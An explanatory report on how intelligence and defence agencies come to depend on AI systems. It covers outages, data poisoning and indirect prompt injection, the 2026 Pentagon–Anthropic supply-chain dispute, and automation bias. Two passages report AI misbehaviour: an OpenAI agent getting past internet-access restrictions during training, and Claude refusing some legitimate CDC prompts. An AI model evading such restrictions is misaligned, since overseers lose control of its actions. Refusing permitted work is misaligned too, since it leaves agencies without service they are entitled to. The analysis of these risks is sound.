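# Agency dependence on AI systems as a strategic vulnerability

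## What it means for an agency to depend on an AI system

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to translate, sort, search, summarise and draft text, and intelligence and defence agencies now do so on a very large scale. Most of the newer tools rely on large language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to generate new text. A few companies build the leading models. An agency that sends its work through such a system can work faster and cover more material, but it also becomes more vulnerable, because anything that stops the system or distorts its output can affect every assessment that passes through it.

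How serious the weakness is depends on what the agency could do without the system and how much its staff trust the output. Officials mostly publish counts of users, which are a poor measure of either.

### Use, dependence and over-reliance

An agency *uses* an AI system when the system takes some part in a task. It *depends* on the system when it cannot do the task to the required standard in the required time without the system. *Over-reliance* means trusting a system's output more than its accuracy on the task warrants.

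Many agencies have used AI without depending on it. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group in Washington, found that managers of intelligence analysts were banning generative AI or limiting it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. An analyst who could read the document instead of asking for a summary loses very little when the tool goes down.

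Suppose a translation unit knows its software gets one sentence in twenty wrong, so it sends every important passage to a human linguist. The unit's trust in the software is well judged, but it still depends on the software because it could not get through a week of intercepts without it. An officer can also over-rely on a tool he doesn't need, for example by copying a chatbot's answer into a brief without opening the original cables, even though they are on his desk and he has a free afternoon to read them.

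An agency can depend on an AI system that it does not run. A headquarters may never open the targeting software but still be unable to plan without the lists that another command produces with it. A minister may trust a paragraph too much without knowing that an AI system drafted it.

The "required time" in the definition matters because it can shrink after an agency adopts a tool. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a tool built by the team of Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. By Hetrick's own figures, it cut a reporting process for the White House's World Cup task force from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. At first the agency doesn't depend on the tool, since anyone can go back to the 20-minute method. But one person can file three such reports an hour by hand and forty with the tool. Once a commander staffs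 the desk on the assumption that each person can file forty an hour, or expects a report within five minutes, the old method no longer meets the requirement and the agency depends on the tool, quite possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

### One report through the analytic pipeline

Martin's *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them, because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or watch its missile sites themselves. When the service uses an AI system, it delegates part of that work in turn. The analytic pipeline shows where this second delegation occurs. It runs from collected material through sorting, retrieval, model output, analyst and reviewer to the finished assessment.

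*The Analytic Edge*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) brief on the analyst of 2020, described what AI might do at most of these steps. Much of that was a forecast at the time. In the invented example used here, a source abroad tells his CIA case officer that tankers have begun delivering fuel at night to a depot near a disputed border.

The AI system has no part in that meeting. The officer writes it up, and in the same week a satellite photographs the depot, an intercept catches a driver complaining about his hours, and nearby residents post about the noise. Software then processes this material, translating the intercept and the posts and tagging everything by time, place, people and event. The CIA has been trying out this kind of work. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists data processing and translation among the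 areas covered by the agency's 300 AI projects. If the software translates a word as "deployment" when it should be "exercise", the error carries through every later stage, and an analyst who doesn't know the language can't notice it.

A ranking model then places the report in the analyst's queue among thousands of others. CSIS imagined rankings that learn from an analyst's portfolio and past searches, much as a shopping site recommends products. Mistakes at this stage are unusually hard to see. An analyst can at least see a bad translation, but a report in position 4,000 goes unread, so nobody questions its ranking.

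Some days later a policymaker asks whether the neighbouring state is preparing to attack. The analyst puts the question to a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model fetches documents and then answers from them. The fuel report can affect the answer only if the search finds it. In this example it does, and the system links the deliveries to rail movements, compares both with last year's pattern, marks the result as abnormal and drafts a key judgment, the short conclusion at the top of an assessment.

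Drafting of this sort is now official policy at the CIA. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and flag trends, but "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Analysts therefore still have to check drafts against the sources and their own knowledge of the country. CSIS saw a real gain in such software because it can propose a rival explanation or bring back a contrary report that an analyst who trusts a few familiar sources may have discounted.

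The reviewer, a senior officer, reads the draft last. Ellis's plan also uses AI at this stage, to compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, which are its rules for sourcing and argument. If the same model wrote the draft and checks it, the check may miss errors the model made in writing it. The finished assessment goes to the policymaker and into the archive, where a later search may retrieve it as evidence, so a wrong judgment can become a source for later ones.

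*Emergent Intelligence* (2025), also in the CIA's journal, proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination concurrently. That would save time, but it might also remove pauses in which a person could have stopped the mistranslated intercept.

### Three exposures

The first risk is that the system stops working. A supplier may withdraw it, a network may fail, an official may order it shut off, or there may not be enough computing power. Computing power can run short without any action by an adversary. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September 2026 that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". Staff at least know when the tool is down, and the harm depends on how well they can work without it.

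The second is that the system's data are corrupted. The service keeps running normally, but the material that the model learned from or consults contains a fault, which may be there for months before a question triggers it. The corruption can be accidental, or it can result from data poisoning, in which an adversary plants material in the data so that the system later gives wrong outputs.

The third exposure is manipulation of the output at the time of use. An adversary might place a misleading document where the system will retrieve it for a particular task, or hide instructions in a web page that the model reads and wrongly follows (indirect prompt injection). Manipulation differs from data corruption mostly in timing, since it affects the current task, while corrupted data stays in the store and affects every question that draws on it. The two can overlap, because a planted page that stays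 in an archive can do both kinds of damage.

In the second and third exposures, a wrong assessment requires over-reliance as well as dependence, because the error has to get past the analyst and the reviewer. An agency could have a fully working manual backup and still publish false assessments for weeks because nobody saw a reason to switch to it.

The risk of leaks is separate from dependence, because an agency that uses an AI system faces it even if it could stop using the system immediately. At the event where Hetrick spoke, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom warned that a system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records could infer which units are least ready, a conclusion that no single document contains.

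### How far agencies rely on these systems in late 2026

The largest published usage figures are for GenAI.mil, the portal through which the Pentagon has offered commercial models to service members, civilian staff and contractors since December 2025. James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. He said roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the portal opened.

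A day later, Stanley said that up to 2 million people used the platform each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. This conflicts with Mazol's total, because a platform can't have more users in a week than it has had in total. Mazol's number may have been out of date, since Kelley (2026) had already reported nearly the same total at the start of July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. By either figure, more than half of the workforce has tried the platform.

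The portal began as a tool for back-office work. It runs on a network for controlled but unclassified information, though Mazol said that frontier models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks. Its half a million near-daily users suggest habit, which can turn into dependence, but that count doesn't show how many of them would miss a deadline without the tool.

The Maven Smart System is better evidence of dependence. Palantir developed Maven, which combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and speeds up target selection. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by late September, after the war with Iran had begun. In March, the deputy defense secretary directed the department to make Maven a program of record by the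 end of the fiscal year, which would give it a permanent place in the department's plans and budgets.

The systems and processes that Maven has replaced are stronger evidence of dependence than the head count. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven took over from "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) notes that it now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), and a licence dated 1 October opened the system to every Marine command. Each replacement removes a fallback. If the older systems and the manual process fall out of use altogether, Maven comes close to being a single point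 of failure, a component whose fault stops or corrupts everything that relies on it.

Terrill also cites an official figure that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that much would take 20,000 people, each reading 300 pages a day. No staff read that much before Maven, so the figure shows dependence only where commanders have come to expect answers drawn from all of it. Officials also credit Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. They are advocates of the system, and the number doesn't show how many strikes the same staff could have planned by older means.

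The CIA publishes plans more readily than numbers. Ellis said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written with no human involvement, and reported that Ellis planned to have AI co-workers in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Ellis spoke after the Pentagon had labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he said that the CIA was looking to spread its work across several vendors, so the agency was aware of at least one of the three exposures.

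### Why agencies adopt anyway

The hardest argument for relying on AI to answer is the volume of data. CSIS quoted the intelligence community's assessment that the pace of new data had "long ago exceeded our collective ability to understand it". It described the analyst of 2020 as coping by relying on a few trusted sources and delivering something good enough, more or less on time. That analyst also made errors, many of them invisible because they came from missing what was in unread reports. A fair comparison is between an AI system's faults and that record, not perfect human reading.

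Hetrick also described an AI agent that cut a cyber workflow in the Army's 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. It isn't clear from the published account whether the result is as good, but if it is, the officers get 85 hours back for work that no tool can do.

Officials add that refusing to adopt AI carries its own risk. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has argued that no approach to new technology is risk-free and that the agency cannot wait for one (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Stanley calls holding back while China advances "unilateral disarmament". In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, fears that without radical change the intelligence community will be obsolete before it knows it.

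These are good reasons to use AI, but not to over-rely on it. Dependence is harder to avoid than over-reliance, because AI helps most with tasks that no feasible number of people could do by hand. An agency that uses AI for those tasks will depend on it. The agency can still choose how much of its other work to put on the same system and how well to check the results.

### A simple model of the loss

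A rough formula shows how those choices combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real agency.

*Wrong assessments = assessments a day × share resting on the tool × share affected by the fault × share that review misses × days until discovery*

An agency that produces 200 assessments a day might use an AI tool for 60% of them. If a fault affects 10% of those, reviewers miss 30% of the bad ones, and the problem goes undiscovered for 30 days, 108 wrong assessments get through. If the agency instead uses the tool for 90% of its assessments, and reviewers have grown so used to it being right that they miss 60% of the bad ones, the same fault lets 324 through.

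Because the factors multiply, wider reliance and weaker review make each other's effects worse. Wider reliance alone raises the total by half, weaker review alone doubles it, and together they triple it. Neither the share that depends on the tool nor the share that review misses can exceed 100%, but the formula sets no limit on the number of days. In the second case, finding the fault after 10 days instead of 30 brings the total back down to 108.

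The model gives every wrong assessment equal weight, which suits accidental faults better than deliberate ones. In the second case, an adversary who corrupts one relevant assessment in a thousand would produce only about three wrong ones, but the harm could still be serious if one of them concerned the fuel depot by the border.

The formula also does not cover a system that stops, because a stoppage produces missing assessments rather than wrong ones. Unless the agency can produce the 60% by other means, it falls another 120 assessments behind each day, minus any its staff can still do by hand.

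## When the supplier or the service stops: the Pentagon and Claude

In 2026, in the middle of a war, the Pentagon removed one of its main AI systems from its classified networks solely because it could not agree on contract terms with the supplier. The system was Claude, a family of large language models from the San Francisco company Anthropic. The removal took about seven months, and the lawsuits and press interviews from that time are an unusually full record of what happens when an agency has to give up a model it relies on.

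### How Claude reached the classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In the second half of that year, Palantir negotiated a deal to use Anthropic's models, as Judson, Wingrove and Eastland reported in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*. The deal brought Claude into Palantir's Maven system.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the next steps in the Pentagon's work with Anthropic. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth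 up to $200 million.

Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks, according to a Reuters story in Military Times. It was the only leading model cleared for some top-secret work, according to two officials cited in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025). Because clearance takes a long time, the first supplier to get it has little or no competition for a while, and staff build their tools on the one model they have. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude therefore came partly from a lack of cleared rivals. In February 2026 an official conceded to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

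### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets without a person deciding.

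Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. He exchanged drafts by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March, and repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it preferred another supplier. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

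The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's limits ever interfered with a real mission. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the limits barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas, which left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. Axios linked the dispute to the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's spokesperson said its talks with the department had not concerned current operations, and Amodei later wrote that the company had never objected to any particular operation.

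On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national security requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a security risk and the second that national security requires it. The threat to compel supply is good evidence that the department depended on Claude, because it would not need to force a company to provide something it could easily replace.

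Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to hand the work to another provider. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

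Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes a Pentagon statement that the designation took effect "immediately". Yet the department kept using Claude in the war. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was requiring it to provide Claude for up to six more months while banning contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department might answer that it was managing a risk it couldn't remove overnight, but that would also mean it depended on Claude.

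### What removal cost

Installing a different model is fairly easy. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American it was "simple". Most of the work is replacing what people have built around the old one.

Maven used many prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of the Reuters sources in Military Times said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. A new model may respond differently to the same prompts. For example, if Claude produced a three-line summary and its replacement produces a full page, a program that expects three lines may fail or cut off important information. Someone has to test each workflow again, including those whose developers have moved to other posts.

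Developers also stood to lose the agents they had built to sift large amounts of data. One official said staff were now doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. The official called the change wasteful, though Reuters gave no figure for the extra hours. Staff still knew how to do these tasks without Claude, but that may be less true after several more years of automation.

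The longest estimate of the delay came from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, who said that certifying a replacement system as secure enough to run on a military network could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months. By Saunders's estimate, a replacement that began certification in March 2026 would be ready between March and September 2027, long after the 180 days ended.

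The department says it moved much faster. On 10 September, just over six months after the determination, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of its classified work had moved to other models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or changing the model inside an approved platform may need less review than fielding a new system. The department may also have hurried the reviews. If it did, it reduced its exposure to loss of service but increased the other two exposures, because a hurried review is more likely to miss corrupted data or a way to manipulate the output.

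Many staff didn't want to change. Some slowed the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude, and one contractor complained that the order came just when the department's IT staff "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The chief information officer of a federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement before the deadline. Going slowly was reasonable for one office, but if many offices do it and there is no settlement, they all have to switch at the last minute.

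The order also affected companies that had never dealt with Anthropic directly. The department told contractors to report how far they relied on Anthropic's products, but some uses were hard to find. A contractor might run Claude inside a service it sold, or have used Claude to write code that now runs without it. According to Reuters' *Pentagon bars contractors from using Anthropic in work for US military* (2026), Amodei read the ban as covering only Claude's direct use in defence contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers likewise concluded that other customers could keep it. Hegseth's post of 27 February had barred contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, so a cautious contractor had to prepare for a broader ban.

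### When Claude left Maven

Work on a replacement began slowly. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley expected it to take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other tools. In September, Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

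He had run the negotiations, and he also admitted that it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. This can only be true of classified systems, since GenAI.mil was already offering other companies' models for unclassified work. He said that the department now wanted several models, an approach that has its own problems.

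The BBC's report of 5 October, republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, gives a different account. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had been using Claude "as recently as last week", including in operations against Iran. They also said that Claude was part of Maven and that much of its intelligence work had gone through it. The report gives no date for the end of Claude's use in Maven, so Michael could be right that Maven had switched months earlier, if the later use of Claude ran through other systems in the remaining 10%. But the sources said that Claude was still in wide use, which is harder to reconcile with a nearly complete migration. Michael had an incentive to present the migration as nearly finished, and the sources included contractors and former officials who may have known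 only parts of the department.

The same day, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was 220 days after Hegseth's first order and more than a month after his deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play".

Even then, the department may have kept some access. When a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities," and not for what Anthropic refused to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That claim is narrower than the October statement.

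Michael says the change has helped users. He told reporters that those who tried newer versions of ChatGPT in Maven liked them "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. An IT contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both may be right, since the models changed between March and September and a fast model can be inconsistent. Neither cited test results on the department's own tasks, so it remains unclear whether the work got better or worse.

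### Two courts, two laws

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She found that Anthropic didn't fit that description, that the designation was arbitrary, and that the government had denied the company a proper chance to respond. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

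Much of Lin's reasoning concerned what Anthropic could do to a model already in use. The department's written case, a four-page memorandum, relied on the company having backdoor access to deployed systems, but by the time of the ruling both sides accepted that it had none. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's conduct didn't match that fear, because soon after the designation it was still seeking a contract and telling the company "we are very close here". She stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

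On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic's motive made no difference to the ruling, though Katsas had no reason to doubt that the company acted "with noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026).

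Katsas also rejected the free-speech claim. In his view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for the company's opinions about AI regulation. He found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

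The rulings can stand together because the laws differ, but the government needed only one valid designation to keep Claude out of defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority stretched a law about hostile foreigners to cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant a rehearing. He noted that since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that sided with the executive.

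### Are a supplier's limits a threat?

The government argues that a commander must be confident before an operation that the system will do what he asks, and that a supplier reduces that confidence by reserving a say over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, calls this "operational uncertainty". Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage" as expected.

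Openly stated limits don't fully resolve this worry, because terms like "mass surveillance" are imprecise. An analyst studying a foreign network may come across thousands of messages from Americans and can't be sure in advance where the supplier would draw the line. Good motives for the limits also don't help a unit whose software has just refused a task. And unlike a company's chief executive, the department has to answer to Congress and the courts for how it uses its lawful powers.

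Anthropic argues that it hid nothing. Sabotage works because the victim doesn't expect it, but the department had read the company's limits, vetted it and given it a clearance with those limits in place. Many products come with conditions of use, and a buyer who dislikes them can choose another product. The company also says its two limits reflect what it knows about how its models fail. On that view, selling a model for a job it can't do reliably puts soldiers and civilians at greater risk than refusing the sale.

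It also argues that the penalty doesn't fit the problem. If the department wanted a supplier without limits, it could have ended the contract and hired one, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. The designation went further and barred every defence contractor from using Claude in its military work. That rule might make other suppliers afraid to disclose a weakness in their own models, which would leave agencies knowing less about the systems they depend on.

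Some of the disagreement is about facts. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. Anthropic says that before the talks collapsed, it offered to drop everything except its two limits, so Michael seems to have described older terms.

The courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the usage policy for the department was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov, and the monitoring tool in that version could not block an answer. The D.C. Circuit looked at the earlier stage when the company trains the model and decides what it will refuse. It also thought Anthropic could in theory send out updates, though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as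 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

These findings are compatible. Anthropic could not have switched Claude off inside a classified network during a strike, but it could decide what the next version would refuse, and an agency that wants to keep up with the best models will eventually need that version. A supplier therefore has much more power over several months than during a single operation.

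The best evidence that trained refusals can block legitimate work comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin saw no evidence that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The majority in Washington still counted such refusals in the government's favour. The episode supports the government's worry about reliability, since nobody at the CDC had chosen those refusals, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic would sabotage a customer.

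### Five causes of interruption

The Pentagon had a great advantage because it chose the end date itself and the supplier kept the service running in the meantime. The invented agency described earlier falls 120 assessments behind each day without its tool. If the tool stops without warning and the agency needs ten days to restore it, the agency falls 1,200 assessments behind. If it gets 180 days' notice and has a working replacement after 170, it does not fall behind. How much warning an agency gets, and whether it can do anything to restore the service, depend largely on why the service stopped.

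Sometimes the customer itself orders an AI service to stop. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the clearest case, but Trump's order of 27 February also covered civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute. Judge Lin blocked the wider ban in late March, so those agencies could work with Anthropic again while the Pentagon could not, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. For an office in a civilian agency, the ban came from far above, and a court partly reversed it within weeks. Planning for such a ban is difficult because the office can waste money by replacing the tool if the ban is lifted, or by waiting if it lasts.

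A supplier can keep a service running but refuse a particular use of it. In September 2025 Albergotti reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because its policy barred domestic surveillance. The policy limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude, and officials complained that it didn't define domestic surveillance precisely. An agency can usually find such limits before it relies on a model by reading the contract and testing the model on its real tasks, though a later version may bring new ones.

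A supplier may pause its own model because it no longer trusts it. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, after one of its agents got past restrictions on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it search, run code or operate other software. The press mostly described a pause in training, and the wording leaves it unclear whether paying customers were affected. An agency whose workflows ran on a model covered by such a pause could lose them within hours, and it would have little ground for complaint, since a supplier that finds a dangerous fault ought to stop. By September 2026 the Pentagon had already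 moved most of its classified work to other suppliers, including OpenAI.

*Technical outage.* On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for many others, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company traced the fault to a configuration file that had grown too large for its software. Switching from one chatbot to the other might not have helped. Models on classified networks don't depend on the public internet in this way, but their own servers, power supplies and configuration files can also fail. Outages usually come without warning but tend to be short, so an agency that can work by hand for a day will cope with most of them.

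An agency outside the United States may lose a service because Washington orders it, even if the agency and the supplier both want to continue. In the best-known case, Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, lost his Microsoft email account after the US government sanctioned him, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. An AI model that drafts or searches case files could be subject to the same kind of order, and moving to another American supplier would not help. Some US allies also use Maven to share intelligence with Washington. If their versions ran on Claude, the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic could have changed the model they used for intelligence without their agreement.

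## Why analysts and officers accept wrong outputs

Staff at the Pentagon knew that they were losing Claude, but nobody gets a notice when a system keeps running and gives wrong answers. The agency then relies on an analyst or reviewer to spot the mistake. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly with pilots and doctors, and have found two opposite errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to miss what the system does not flag, despite contrary evidence. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an automated recommendation even when it is the better guide.

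### Omission and commission

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two errors that come from automation bias. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alert, and an error of commission by following the system's wrong advice.

An analyst could make either error with the fuel depot by the border. If the ranking model puts the source's report in position 4,000 and she concludes that the border is quiet, she has made an error of omission. She makes an error of commission if she signs a draft that has "deployment" where the intercept had "exercise", despite a contrary embassy report on her desk.

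Experts make these errors too. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), a false alert told pilots to shut down an engine. Every pilot shut it down, though they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. Organisations can make these errors as well. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite the UK Post Office, which trusted a faulty accounting system over the people who ran its branches. The authorities wrongly prosecuted 736 of them.

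A more accurate tool doesn't necessarily help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied.

One likely reason is that checking an accurate tool rarely turns up a mistake. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each check will find a mistake about every three hours if the tool is wrong once in 20 answers, but only about every 33 hours if it is wrong once in 200. Most people would stop checking, and for any single answer they would probably be right to skip the check.

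A more accurate tool can let more errors through if reviewers check its outputs less carefully. In a hypothetical example, a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, so 20 get through. The agency then buys a tool that is wrong in only 40 of 1,000, but the reviewers relax and catch 40% of the mistakes, so 24 get through. This happens whenever the share of mistakes that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Lyell and Coiera's finding doesn't prove that real agencies reach this point. It is based on a comparison of steady and unsteady tools, so consistency may matter as much as accuracy. I expect a better tool to leave fewer errors in most cases, though fewer people will be looking for them.

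### Over-trust: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's air-defence missile system. It can identify and fire at a target by itself, or recommend one and wait for an operator to approve. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace Patriot crews' over-trust to the Army's choices. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Its training emphasised rote drills over judgment. The system also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was only recommending targets, and a person confirmed the mistake. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto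 fully automated system", as Breaking Defense quotes him.

The enemy missiles the crews were looking for were also very rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If a system mistook one sortie in a thousand for an enemy missile, it would produce 41 false targets alongside nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong more than four times in five, even though the system classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly.

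An approval step is of little use if the person approving has no independent grounds to refuse. After the Tornado shootdown, the Army introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control, but the F-18 shootdown still followed.

Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys and develops software. In an earlier Patriot failure in 1991, the computer lost precision in tracking missiles after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system so long without a restart. Scepticism would not have revealed the fault to a crew, which limits what any remedy aimed at individuals can do.

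### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, an air-defence system much like Patriot, but the Navy trained its crews to put their own judgment first. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the case as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

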